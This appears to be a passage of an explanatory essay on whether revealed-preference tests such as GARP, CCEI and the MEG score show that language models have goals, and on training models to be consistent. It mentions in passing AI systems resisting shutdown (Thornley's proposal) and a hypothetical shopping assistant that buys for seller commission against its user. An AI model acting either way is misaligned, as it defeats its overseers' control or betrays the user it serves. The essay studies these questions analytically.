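Anyone applying a consistency test has to decide which outcomes count as the same, and the mathematics doesn't determine that choice. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo imagines an agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, another $50 to go on to Berkeley, and another $50 to return to San Francisco. If its preferences are about the state of the world at a given moment, and it could have stayed where it was, it has paid $150 for nothing, but if they are about the whole course of events, it may have wanted a round trip.

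Ngo points out that no coherence theorem requires preferences to be about momentary states, and that many ordinary goals aren't. For example, an author may want at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years, and no single snapshot of the world has to contain enough information to show whether she succeeded. A musician who wants to play a whole song isn't satisfied by playing the last note and wrongly believing that he played the rest.

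But if preferences can depend on the whole course of events, Shah's construction applies again, and no behaviour counts as incoherent. Even snapshots don't fully avoid this problem, because the traveller who returns to San Francisco is older and remembers the trip, so the state is never exactly the same. We usually ignore such differences because they don't matter to us. Ngo concludes that formal coherence is a poor way to predict real behaviour, and that it would be better to talk about goal-directedness and admit that it is partly subjective. He has since added a note saying that he doubts his two definitions are useful, though he stands by the broad argument.

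A GARP test is narrower than either definition because it counts only the quantities of a few goods. This restriction lets the test rule out some patterns of choice, but it also limits what a pass can mean. The researcher has decided in advance that the day, the wording and previous purchases don't matter, so a chooser with a clear aim can fail. Suppose a canteen manager has promised a vegetable-heavy menu on Mondays and a fish-heavy menu on Tuesdays. If vegetables are expensive on Monday and fish is expensive on Tuesday, she may well make the two contradictory purchases above, with fish as the first good.

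### Rules that pass without a goal

GARP excludes a great deal, but some very simple rules still pass it. Here are three, for a chooser with 12 to spend.

| Rule | Bought at prices (1, 2) | Bought at prices (2, 1) | A utility function that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend half the money on each good | (6, 3) | (3, 6) | $x_1 \times x_2$ |
| Buy equal quantities | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | $\min(x_1, x_2)$ |
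| Spend everything on the first good | (12, 0) | (6, 0) | $x_1$ |

Each rule passes at any prices and budgets, however many questions the researcher asks. If the chooser buys equal quantities of each good, purchases can differ only in size. Each time, the chooser could have afforded any smaller purchase but no larger one. Revealed preferences therefore run only from larger bundles to smaller ones and can't form a cycle. The same reasoning applies to the chooser who buys only the first good.

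None of these rules involves planning or uses any information about what the goods are for. If a researcher relabelled the second good as poison, the half-and-half program would still spend half its money on it and get a perfect score.

A pass is evidence against random choice, but it can't distinguish a model that follows one of these rules from one that pursues a goal. Suppose we think a model is equally likely to be choosing at random, following one of these rules, or pursuing a goal that can be written as a utility function over the bundles. We give it ten budget problems, five at each of two sets of prices. A random chooser passes about 25% of the time, and the other two kinds of chooser always pass. If the model passes, the probability that it was choosing at random falls from 33% to about 11%, and the other two probabilities rise to about 44% each. More problems can push the probability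 of random choice towards zero and the other two towards 50%, but those two will stay equal because both kinds of chooser always pass.

An agent can follow a rule because it has a goal. An investor may keep half her money in shares and half in bonds because she has decided that this split is best for her retirement. Her purchases would look exactly like the program's. But if she learned that the bond issuer was about to go bankrupt, she would sell the bonds, while the program would buy more as the price fell. An ordinary GARP test changes only prices and incomes, so it never creates the situation in which the investor and the program would behave differently.

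### Four sets of preferences, or one rule?

The GPT-3.5 experiment gives a hint about which kind of chooser that model was. Besides measuring consistency, Chen and colleagues fitted a utility function to the model's choices in each of the four kinds of problem. The function has two main parameters. One is the weight given to one good relative to the other, where 0.5 means they count equally. The other is the function's curvature, which determines how strongly the chooser responds to prices.

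The fitted values were almost the same for lotteries, delayed payments, gifts to a stranger and food. The weights ranged from 0.501 to 0.512, and the curvature from 0.466 to 0.520.

If GPT-3.5's choices reflect four sets of preferences, those sets are oddly alike. Equal weights would make sense for a lottery with even odds, but they would also mean that GPT-3.5 valued money in a month as much as money today, and a stranger's payment as much as its own. It could have those preferences, but it is harder to see why its willingness to swap meat for tomatoes should match its tolerance for risk.

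A single numerical rule would explain the match more simply. With both parameters at exactly one half, the standard function of this kind ranks bundles by $\sqrt{x_1} + \sqrt{x_2}$. Suppose that a point buys $n_1$ units of the first good or $n_2$ units of the second. At the best choice, one more point must add the same utility whichever good the chooser spends it on, so

$$\frac{n_1}{2\sqrt{x_1}} = \frac{n_2}{2\sqrt{x_2}}.$$

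The quantities are therefore in the ratio $n_1^2$ to $n_2^2$. The chooser spends $x_1/n_1$ points on the first good and $x_2/n_2$ on the second, so the points are in the ratio $n_1$ to $n_2$.

Maximizing this function means dividing the points in proportion to the two numbers in the question. If a point buys 2 units of meat or 1 unit of tomatoes, two thirds of the points go on meat. The fitted parameters vary a little around one half, but any combination of them would put the share spent on the cheaper good within about five percentage points of two thirds. A model could follow this rule without using any information about whether the question was about meat or money.

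This is an inference from the fitted numbers, and other evidence from the same experiment only partly supports it. The researchers also restated the prices as points per unit. A model that still divided its points in proportion to the numbers would then have bought equal quantities of both goods, whatever their prices. That roughly fits the risk problems, where relative quantities were almost unrelated to relative prices, but not the social problems, where GPT-3.5 tended to buy more of the more expensive good. Buying equal quantities would also have satisfied GARP, but GPT-3.5's consistency dropped sharply. So if it followed the proportional rule in the original version, it must have done something else at least some of the time in the restated one.

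Two further experiments could help distinguish preferences from a rule about numbers. The first would change the numbers but keep the meaning, by quoting meat in grams and tomatoes in kilograms. A chooser with stable preferences would buy the same food as before, while a model that divides its points in proportion to the numbers would spend nearly everything on meat. The second would keep the numbers but change the meaning, by saying that the tomatoes are rotten or that the stranger is a millionaire. The choices should change if they reflect preferences about food and people, but not if they follow a rule about numbers. A model could get a perfect GARP score in every one of these conditions, so the researcher would have to compare the choices themselves.

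### Is a goal the best way to predict the system?

Ronny Fernandez's reply to Shah, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, proposes a way to distinguish the twitching robot from a system that really pursues goals. He agrees that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, but he would call a system goal-directed only if modelling it as a utility maximizer is the best way to predict what it will do.

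"Best" could mean the least work. To predict a chess program's next move, it is much easier to ask what you would do in its position if you wanted to win than to go through its source code by hand. "Best" could also mean the shortest description. A program that predicts the twitching robot could print "twitch" over and over. A program that modelled the whole world and searched for the action with the highest score under Shah's function would be far longer and no more accurate.

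You also can't use Shah's function to predict what the robot will do, because you have to know that before you can write the function down. Fernandez compares it to explaining an event by saying that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it.

By this standard, the half-and-half program isn't goal-directed, despite its perfect GARP score. Its rule takes one line, while a description in terms of goals makes the same predictions but needs both the function $x_1 \times x_2$ and a procedure for finding the affordable bundle that maximizes it. If GPT-3.5 was dividing its points in proportion to the numbers, that one rule would also be shorter than four utility functions.

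Shah replied to Fernandez that the definition includes too much. Many people without technical training predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptop wants something, but they have no reason to worry that it will take over the world. Another commenter questioned whether the definition helps us decide whether a system would deceive us. To find out whether a utility maximizer is the best model of the system, we would have to work out how the system behaves, and by then we could probably tell directly whether it would deceive us.

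*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which quantifies a similar idea. It draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. MEG measures how much better we can predict a system's decisions if we assume it is pursuing a certain goal than if we guess at random.

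Their main example is a mouse that sees a piece of cheese to its left or its right and then runs one way or the other. Suppose it runs towards the cheese 80% of the time. To calculate its MEG, we need a prediction of how a cheese-seeking mouse would behave, and we shouldn't assume that such a mouse is perfect. So for each level of success a mouse could have, we take the most random behaviour that achieves it. Here, success 80% of the time gives the best predictions. We then compare the logarithm of the probability that this model gives to each of the mouse's actual decisions with the logarithm of 1/2, which is what a coin toss would give:

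$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 - \ln \tfrac{1}{2} \approx -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.$$

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible for a choice between two options, and one that runs at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because always avoiding the cheese is as unlikely to be an accident as always finding it.

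For a system with policy $\pi$, meaning the probabilities with which it takes each action in each situation, and a utility function $U$, the general definition is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_D \left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right].$$

The sum is over the system's decisions $D$. $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is what each decision depends on, such as the position of the cheese, and $|D|$ is the number of options. The maximum is over the policies $\pi'$ that are as random as possible for the level of expected utility they achieve.

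If the utility function is unknown, the researcher takes the highest score over a class of utility functions. The class has to be limited, because otherwise Shah's construction would apply again. MacDermott and colleagues limit it to functions of chosen variables, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. A system always scores 0 with respect to variables it can't affect.

### Computing the score

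To use MEG, a researcher must therefore specify which variables are the system's decisions, what each decision can depend on, and which outcomes the system's utility might depend on. They must also be able to run other policies in the same environment, because a record of past behaviour isn't enough.

The calculation starts with a guess about how rational the system is, expressed as a number $\beta$. A standard algorithm works backwards from the last decision to find the policy that matches this guess. The program raises $\beta$ if the real system achieves more utility than that policy and lowers it if the system achieves less. This always leads to the best value, because the accuracy of the predictions has a single peak as $\beta$ varies. When the utility function is unknown, the program adjusts it along with $\beta$. If the function is a neural network, the program may get stuck at a solution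 that isn't the best, so the result is only a lower bound.

MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a small grid world, where an agent had to cross from one corner to another along the edge of a cliff while wind sometimes pushed it towards the drop. The more often the agent moved at random, the lower its score. When the researchers enlarged the target area, agents that behaved optimally also scored lower for the original goal of reaching it, since reaching a large target is weaker evidence of trying. But the score stayed high if the program could select the utility function itself. The agents were heading for the nearest part of the target, so a function that rewarded only those squares predicted their behaviour better.

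### Where MEG and GARP disagree

The mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time is somewhat goal-directed according to MEG. But if we treat its runs as choices between cheese and no cheese, and assume that more cheese is better, it fails a GARP-style test the first time it runs the wrong way. The canteen manager's purchases violate GARP, but she would get a high MEG score with the menu as the outcome, because her menus are easy to predict from the goal of keeping her promise.

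A program can also pass GARP perfectly but score 0 on MEG. Suppose it always spends everything on the first good, and a researcher measures its MEG with respect to the health of the people the food is meant for. If the food never reaches them, the program can't affect their health, so it scores 0.

However, MEG is no better than GARP if the researcher chooses the wrong outcome. Suppose the half-and-half program chooses from eleven ways to divide its money, and the researcher treats the bundle it picks as the outcome. The even split always maximizes the product of the quantities, so a utility function equal to that product predicts every choice with certainty. The program gets the maximum score, $\ln 11$, or about 2.4. MacDermott and colleagues warn that any system that always acts the same way in the same situation can get the maximum score with respect to its own actions. They say that measuring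 a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it produces wouldn't be very informative.

Most budget experiments on language models have nothing else to measure, because the choices have no consequences. To look for a goal with MEG, a researcher would have to give the purchases consequences, such as a simulated household whose health depends on its food, and check whether the model's choices follow those consequences. The simulation wouldn't necessarily have to cover many years, because MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system affects a distant outcome only through a nearer one, it must appear at least as goal-directed towards the nearer one.

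### Abilities and beliefs

Everitt and colleagues take a different approach in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). They give a model a goal and assess how fully it uses its abilities to achieve it. They also test those abilities separately, on smaller tasks. If a model measures accurately when that is its only task, but carelessly when measuring is one step towards a larger goal, its poor result on the larger task isn't due to a lack of ability. They found that most of the models they tested weren't fully goal-directed.

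This test could disagree with GARP in both directions. A model may answer budget questions by a consistent rule but make little effort on a long task. Another may work as hard as it can towards any goal it is given, but answer budget questions inconsistently when told only to choose what it likes. Everitt and colleagues measure commitment to a goal that someone else has supplied, while a GARP test is usually meant to measure preferences the model already has. A system with no preferences of its own could still be dangerous if it were very good at pursuing the goals people gave it.

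Yamin and colleagues, who estimate the costs behind a model's decisions, add beliefs to the picture. Suppose a model advises doctors, and it recommends treatment whenever it thinks the probability of a disease is above 20%. At that threshold, treating and not treating must be equally good, so

$$0.2 \times (\text{cost of missing a case}) = 0.8 \times (\text{cost of needless treatment}).$$

The model is therefore acting as if a missed case were four times as bad as needless treatment. A GARP score can't show this ratio. The method could also help explain some GARP failures. When GPT-3.5 bought more of an expensive good, asking it what each unit cost might have shown whether it had misread the price.

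But inferring a goal from a good fit is no safer here than it was with Afriat's theorem. A program that compares a probability with 0.2 and prints "treat" would produce the same estimate without any concern for patients. Yamin and colleagues' method does add a link between choices and their expected consequences. If the model changed its threshold sensibly when told that the treatment had become more harmful, that would be better evidence that it was taking the consequences into account.

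### Does goal-directedness depend on who is looking?

Fernandez admits that his definition is relative to an observer. Which model of a system takes the least work depends on what the observer knows and can compute. The shortest description depends on the programming language, although changing the language can alter the comparison by at most a fixed amount. This limit is more useful for complicated systems than for simple ones, because when a system's whole behaviour fits in one line of code, the fixed amount could easily be larger than the difference in length between the two descriptions.

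MEG depends on which variables the observer chooses. A low score may mean only that the observer left out the variables relevant to the system's goals, and MacDermott and colleagues describe the score as the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides. They suggest that researchers may eventually do better by examining a neural network's internal workings. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), however, Rajcic and Søgaard consider both behavioural and internal approaches and conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively.

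Taken far enough, this would make the term "goal-directed" nearly meaningless. A commenter on Fernandez's post argues that even a bottle cap could count as goal-directed, because someone made it to keep liquid in and it does so very well. The list of goods and the assumption that more is better in a GARP test are also somebody's choices. The test looks more objective because anyone who accepts those choices and runs it on the same record will get the same answer.

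Still, observers who describe a system differently can often agree on an experiment to test their descriptions. One may say that a model wants a healthy diet for the household it shops for, and another that it divides its points in proportion to the numbers on the page. If the researcher tells the model that half the household has become allergic to tomatoes, the first observer would expect it to buy fewer tomatoes and the second would expect no change. A model that passes GARP could produce either result.

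## What does failing show, and can training remove the failures?

Failing a GARP test proves only that no single non-satiated utility function over the stated goods explains all the chooser's choices. The chooser may have made a mistake, or it may have wanted something that the record leaves out.

Several very different choosers could make the two purchases from the introduction, (2, 4) at prices (1, 2) and (4, 2) at prices (2, 1), with 10 to spend each time. Telling these choosers apart requires a further experiment.

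### Bad sums and different labels

A model with consistent preferences can still fail the test because it makes arithmetic errors. Suppose its goal is to buy as many items as possible, but it treats 1.11 as larger than 1.9, perhaps because 11 is larger than 9. With 19 to spend at prices (1.9, 1.11), it buys ten units of the first good, although ten units of the second would have cost only 11.1. When the prices are swapped, it buys ten units of the second good. These two choices give a CCEI of 0.58. A researcher can check for this error by asking the model which good is cheaper. If it answers wrongly, and the violations disappear when the prices are given as 190 and 111 cents, the problem is arithmetic.

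A model may do every sum correctly but fail because it is sensitive to wording. It might spend 80% of its money on a yoghurt labelled "95% fat-free", but only 20% on the same yoghurt labelled "5% fat". If yoghurt is the first good and the label changes from "5% fat" to "95% fat-free" between the purchases, the model will buy (2, 4) and then (4, 2). It can say which good is cheaper, and it passes if every question uses the same label.

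Language model training may encourage this sensitivity. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) considers a model that learns to predict the text of two writers who disagree about a claim. Suppose the one who believes it wrote 80% of the formal text and the one who denies it wrote 80% of the informal text. A perfect predictor would give the claim a probability of 80% after a formal question and 20% after an informal one. More data wouldn't remove the difference, because both probabilities correctly predict the text. This result is about probabilities, but a model that had learned from shoppers with different styles and tastes could show the same pattern in its purchases.

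### Aims that the record leaves out

A chooser's preferences between bundles can also change with its circumstances. Suppose a household wants equal quantities of two foods in its cupboard. Before the first shopping trip it has two units of the first food left over, so it buys (2, 4) and ends up with (4, 4). Before the second trip it has two units of the second food left, so it buys (4, 2) and again ends up with (4, 4). The household's aim is the same both times, but the test uses only the purchases and can record a violation. A researcher can check for this by stating the same leftovers in every question, or by adding the leftovers to the recorded bundles. If the violations disappear, they came from the change in circumstances.

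An assistant may also fail GARP because its goal depends on the prices, which GARP doesn't allow. Suppose a user asks an assistant to buy wine for a dinner party. The assistant assumes that the user wants to impress the guests, so it spends 80% of the money on whichever wine costs more. The purchases are again (2, 4) and (4, 2), and the goal is again stable. To test this explanation, the researcher could tell the assistant that the guests won't know what the wines cost. An assistant trying to satisfy the user should then stop favouring the expensive wine, whereas one that has confused the prices should carry on as before.

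Some choosers have an ideal amount of each good, beyond which more is worse. Suppose someone wants to get as close as possible to an ideal of (3, 3) but must spend exactly 14. At prices (1, 2) they buy (4, 5), and at prices (2, 1) they buy (5, 4). Each bundle would have cost only 13 at the other prices, so the purchases violate GARP. An easy check is to let the chooser leave money unspent, in which case this one would buy (3, 3) both times.

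Seror (2026), in *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point*, works out what such a chooser's record can look like. He keeps the Afriat inequalities but lets $\lambda_t$, the utility of extra money, be negative, and he adds the unknown ideal $y$ as if it were one more observation, with the highest utility $u_0$:

$$u_s \le u_0 \le u_t + \lambda_t \, p_t \cdot (y - x_t).$$

This alone rules nothing out, because indifference between all bundles again fits any record of choices. Seror therefore also requires that utility rise toward the ideal. For each good, $\lambda_t$ times the price times the remaining distance to the ideal must not be negative, and the sum over all goods must be positive unless the chooser has already reached the ideal.

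In the example, this means the ideal has either at least as much of both goods as (4, 5) or at most as much of both, and the same holds for (5, 4). If it had at least as much of both goods as each bundle, ordinary GARP would apply, and the record fails GARP, so the ideal must contain at most 4 units of each good. Budgets that start from other corners of the answer space, as in Seror's moral survey of language models, narrow the range further. Seror also asked 469 French people two questions about policy priorities, each under 19 different budgets. On average, an ideal point could explain 82% of a person's constrained answers. For the median respondent, the possible ideals covered less than 1% of the answer space.

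These explanations can overlap. The wine buyer may also be bad at arithmetic, so a check that removes only some of the violations doesn't settle which explanations apply.

### Options that the agent does not rank

An agent may also fail because its preferences are incomplete. Economists call preferences complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Elliott Thornley's essay *There are no coherence theorems* calls the absence of both a preferential gap. If an agent is indifferent between two options, a small improvement to one will make the agent prefer it. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose a pot of eleven over either. But someone with a gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have no preference when the egg comes with an extra dollar.

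A forced choice hides this gap, because the test records every choice as a preference. For example, an assistant shops for a couple and considers one basket better than another only if it is better for one partner and no worse for the other. One partner cares only about the first good, and the other only about the second. At any prices, every way of spending the whole budget is acceptable, because the assistant can't give one partner more without giving the other less. It may therefore buy (2, 4) and later (4, 2). The test would then record two contradictory preferences that the assistant doesn't have.

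A researcher can look for gaps in a model's preferences by making one option slightly better. If a model chooses (2, 4) and (4, 2) equally often, the researcher can offer (2, 4) against (4.1, 2). An indifferent model should always choose the improved bundle, while a model with a gap may keep choosing either. Random variation in a language model's choices can look much like a gap, so the researcher would need to try improvements of several sizes.

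### Does inconsistency cost anything?

Inconsistent preferences are usually called a defect because they lose the chooser money. Gustafsson (2022) defends this view in *Money-Pump Arguments* with the kind of circular trade behind the money pump index, in which the chooser pays to end up where they started.

An agent that foresees the whole sequence of trades might refuse the first one. Gustafsson replies that other versions of the money pump work even against agents with foresight. He also argues that sticking resolutely to a plan is a less satisfactory way to avoid the pump than it appears.

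Inconsistent choices can waste money even when no trader is involved. As in Echenique's example, the chooser who bought (2, 4) and (4, 2) would have spent 16 instead of 20 by buying each bundle at the other's prices. The extra 4 is a real loss if the goods can be stored and only the total quantity of each matters, but the chooser could have avoided it only by knowing the later prices in advance.

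There is some evidence that language models are exploitable. Andrews reports that Alina Chadwick, Anson Kahng and Jens Kipper (2025) showed how to construct money pumps from language models' intransitive preferences. They also constructed Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss, from the models' inconsistent probabilities. They proposed correcting the models' outputs without retraining. *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* goes further and argues that any system that works by predicting the next word is guaranteed to have intransitive preferences. Even if this is right, the intransitivity needn't show up in a particular test. GPT-3.5, for example, satisfied GARP in most of its runs with the standard wording.

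However, a GARP failure doesn't show that a trader could make money from the model. The money pump index calculates what a trader could extract if the model's purchases revealed which trades it would accept, but budget experiments don't offer it any trades. The household with the cupboard would refuse a series of trades that returned it to its original bundle with less money, because its ranking of the bundles doesn't change while its leftovers stay the same. To find out whether a model is exploitable, a researcher should offer it the trades and measure how much it loses.

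### Can an agent with gaps avoid being exploited?

Thornley argues that incomplete preferences don't have to leave an agent worse off. He disputes the claim that theorems show any agent to be at risk of pursuing a dominated strategy unless it maximizes expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some way the agent cares about and no worse in any other. Thornley examines the theorems that people usually cite and finds that none of them proves this risk. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for instance, shows that an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms, including completeness, but it doesn't establish anything about dominated strategies.

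One money pump is aimed at incomplete preferences. Suppose an agent prefers A to a slightly worse version, A−, but doesn't rank B against either. It trades A for B, then B for A−. Neither trade goes against its preferences, but it ends up with A− when it could have kept A.

Thornley's solution is a policy of never choosing an option worse than one the agent has already turned down. After giving up A, the agent would refuse A− and keep B. He proves that the policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming, and it can plan ahead. Suppose the agent gives up A to choose between B and C. It would do this only if at least one of them isn't worse than A. If B is worse than A, the agent must choose C under the policy. This could go against its preferences only if C were worse than B. But then, by transitivity,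 C would also be worse than A, and the agent wouldn't have given up A for two worse options.

Gustafsson's stronger money pump for incomplete preferences relies on the principle that only the options still ahead affect whether a choice is rational. Thornley replies that an AI system using his policy wouldn't follow this principle, because it would take into account the options it had turned down.

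One commenter on the essay found completeness quite reasonable and asked for a plausible example of a powerful, useful system without it. Others suggested a system that would need too much computation to work out complete preferences, and one that imitates people, whose own preferences may be incomplete. Another objected that the policy requires memory, which uses resources, and may not help against an adversary that decides which options the agent gets.

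Charlie Steiner's reply matters most for GARP. He points out that an agent following the policy will look from the outside as if its preferences were complete, at least once it has made enough choices. This also holds in a budget test. When the couple's assistant bought (2, 4), it turned down (6, 2), which is better than (4, 2). The policy therefore forbids it from buying (4, 2) later. The same reasoning covers longer cycles of strict comparisons. Going round the cycle, we must reach a purchase that is revealed preferred to one the agent made later. The agent therefore turned down an improved version of the later bundle before buying it, which breaks the policy. (If the later budget is small enough, every option may be worse than something the agent turned down, so the policy would need an exception.)

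An agent with gaps in its preferences can pass GARP if it remembers its earlier choices, but may fail if it answers each question in a new conversation. That failure doesn't necessarily mean its preferences are defective. Thornley notes that an agent can end up with a dominated outcome because it doesn't know what offers are coming. A failure in a single conversation, with all the prices stated at the start, is better evidence of a defect.

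### Do losses push systems towards coherence?

Grace argues that losses from inconsistency will tend to make AI systems more coherent. The system may detect the losses and change its own preferences, its designers may change it, or more coherent competitors may replace it.

One of her examples is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, then pays $2 more for morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. Some utility function fits this sequence, such as one that values agreeing to things. But if the assistant really wants the user to have both money and a good membership, and weighs these differently each time, it has a reason to change.

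Grace's argument is therefore about the preferences inside the system, and a GARP score may be a poor guide to the pressure on a system to change them. The household loses nothing it cares about by restocking its cupboard, so it has no reason to change. The model that misread 1.11 has a reason to improve its arithmetic, but not to change its preferences.

She also expects the changes to be small. An agent that sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen will probably settle on a number in between, such as twelve, rather than develop a strange new goal. She expects it to become more goal-directed, because it would pursue its original aims more effectively once it stopped working against itself. But she doesn't know how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years, and the argument may not apply to a system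 with nothing like preferences.

In the discussion below Grace's essay, Richard Ngo objected that nobody has explained what preferences are inside a real system. He compared utility to health points in a video game, which are well defined in the game but wouldn't help anyone design an artificial liver. Shah largely agreed with Grace once she distinguished having some drive towards an outcome from pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. The pressure might turn such a drive into consistent, effective pursuit, but Shah doubted that an intelligent system must have any drive to begin with.

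Evidence is mixed on whether more advanced language models choose more rationally. Andrews cites a 2023 study by Hagendorff and co-authors in which later generations of models departed less from rational choice. But Bini, Cong and colleagues found that more advanced models became more human-like on tasks about preferences, while large advanced models often gave rational answers on tasks about beliefs. Telling the models to decide rationally reduced their biases, which suggests that some failures come from how a model approaches the question. Developers may be able to fix these failures without changing the model's preferences.

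### Penalizing inconsistency during training

Andrews proposes to apply such pressure deliberately. During training, a program would generate budget problems, collect the model's answers and add a penalty of 1 − CCEI. It would vary the setting between batches, for example from groceries to retirement savings. A second model could look for problems likely to expose contradictions. The program would also describe the same problem in several ways and penalize contradictions between the answers.

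For the purchases of (2, 4) and (4, 2), the CCEI is 0.8 and the penalty is 0.2. If the model changed the second purchase to (3.5, 3), which also costs 10, the penalty would fall to 0.05, because that bundle would have cost 9.5 at the first prices. If it chose (3, 4) instead, the penalty would be zero, because that bundle would have cost 11 at the first prices. The penalty falls gradually, so training can reward partial improvements. In a long record, however, the CCEI usually depends on a single comparison, so small changes to most of the answers would not affect the penalty.

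Andrews reports no training run with this penalty, and nobody else appears to have published one. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, object that the penalty might interfere with training in unexpected ways and that developers would have to decide how much weight to give it. They also doubt that the CCEI is reliable enough to be a target, since it is sensitive to how researchers design the measurement.

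The closest experiment so far concerns probabilities. Dragonevskiy trained language models against a trader that looks for Dutch books, sets of bets that guarantee the model a loss. If a model gives a claim a probability of 70% and its negation 50%, for example, the trader can sell it a bet on each for 1.20 in total. Exactly one of the bets will win and pay 1, so the trader is guaranteed a profit of 0.20, or 0.10 per bet. Before training, models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters lost up to 0.15 per unit staked.

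Training cut the losses from negations to about a hundredth of what they had been, and the improvement carried over to a more complex pattern that the models hadn't trained on. But half the runs ended with uninformative answers. A model can avoid these losses, for example, by giving every claim a probability of 50%. Dragonevskiy then added a term that rewards well-calibrated probabilities, and the models became consistent without losing accuracy. Even so, when the largest model was almost perfectly consistent, it was also almost certain of most of its answers, and a model that is always certain can be perfectly consistent even if it is often wrong.

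A penalty based on the CCEI could go wrong in a similar way. The half-and-half program incurs no penalty, so a model could avoid one by learning to split its money equally in anything that looks like a budget problem. Dragonevskiy could prevent a collapse by comparing the model's probabilities with known facts. But preferences can't be checked that way, so developers would need other evidence of what the model should choose, such as the user's own choices.

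### Learning to predict from consistent shoppers

Aguiar and Kashaev used GARP differently, to filter the training data. They further trained Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts series of numbers, on 50,000 simulated shoppers who each made 50 choices among three goods. For each choice, the simulation drew random ways to spend the budget until one kept the shopper's record consistent with GARP.

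They then tested the model on 154 people from an earlier experiment, who had each divided a budget among three assets 50 times. They gave the model each person's first 35 choices and the prices for the last 15, and it predicted the last 15 choices. The table gives the average distance between the predicted and actual bundles.

| Choices predicted | Before the extra training | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
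| 1 | 20.53 | 14.09 | 31% |
| 5 | 16.97 | 14.04 | 17% |
| 10 | 16.83 | 13.92 | 17% |
| 15 | 17.29 | 14.23 | 18% |

Random guessing from each budget gave errors of about 30. The extra training helped even though only 20 of the 154 people satisfied GARP, but over ten choices it made the predictions worse for 33 people.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from training on choices that satisfy GARP. The simulated shoppers also always spent exactly 100 and could afford less of a good when its price rose, and the original model's choices may not have reflected either constraint. Aguiar and Kashaev compared the trained model with the original and with random guesses. A fairer comparison would be with a model trained on simulated shoppers who had the same budgets but didn't have to satisfy GARP.

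The experiment also doesn't show that training made a model's own choices coherent, because Chronos-2 was predicting people's choices. If a person's choices violate GARP, a perfect forecast of them violates it too. Aguiar and Kashaev suggest checking whether the model's predictions satisfy GARP, but they report only how accurate the predictions were.

### What would a pass mean after training?

If a developer trains a model to satisfy GARP and it then passes the test, Afriat's theorem still applies, so some utility function fits its answers. But the pass is weaker evidence about how the model behaves outside the test, because the model may have learned only how to answer budget problems. Without such training, consistent answers to unfamiliar budget problems suggest that the model has some general way of choosing.

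In Dragonevskiy's experiment, the improvement from training carried over to a new way of phrasing negations, but some of it remained specific to the wording used in training. A researcher should therefore test the model on tasks that don't resemble the training problems. For example, the model could manage a simulated office's supplies for a month, with the prices scattered through emails, and the researcher could reconstruct the budgets afterwards.

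Training can also remove sensible behaviour. Penalizing the household for inconsistent purchases would teach it to ignore what was already in the cupboard. Penalizing an assistant for preferential gaps could teach it to favour one partner consistently. Thornley has proposed incomplete preferences as a way to keep AI systems from resisting shutdown, and training for complete preferences could work against that. Developers should find out why a model fails before they penalize it.

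Coherence also doesn't make a model's objective good. Andrews stresses that the penalty largely doesn't favor particular values and can't replace other forms of training. Suppose an assistant buys what its user wants in nine purchases out of ten, and in the tenth buys what earns the seller the most commission. It could become consistent by correcting the one bad purchase or by changing the nine good ones, and the penalty would be zero either way. If Grace is right that coherent agents pursue their aims more effectively, an assistant that consistently served the seller would do more harm than one that did so occasionally.
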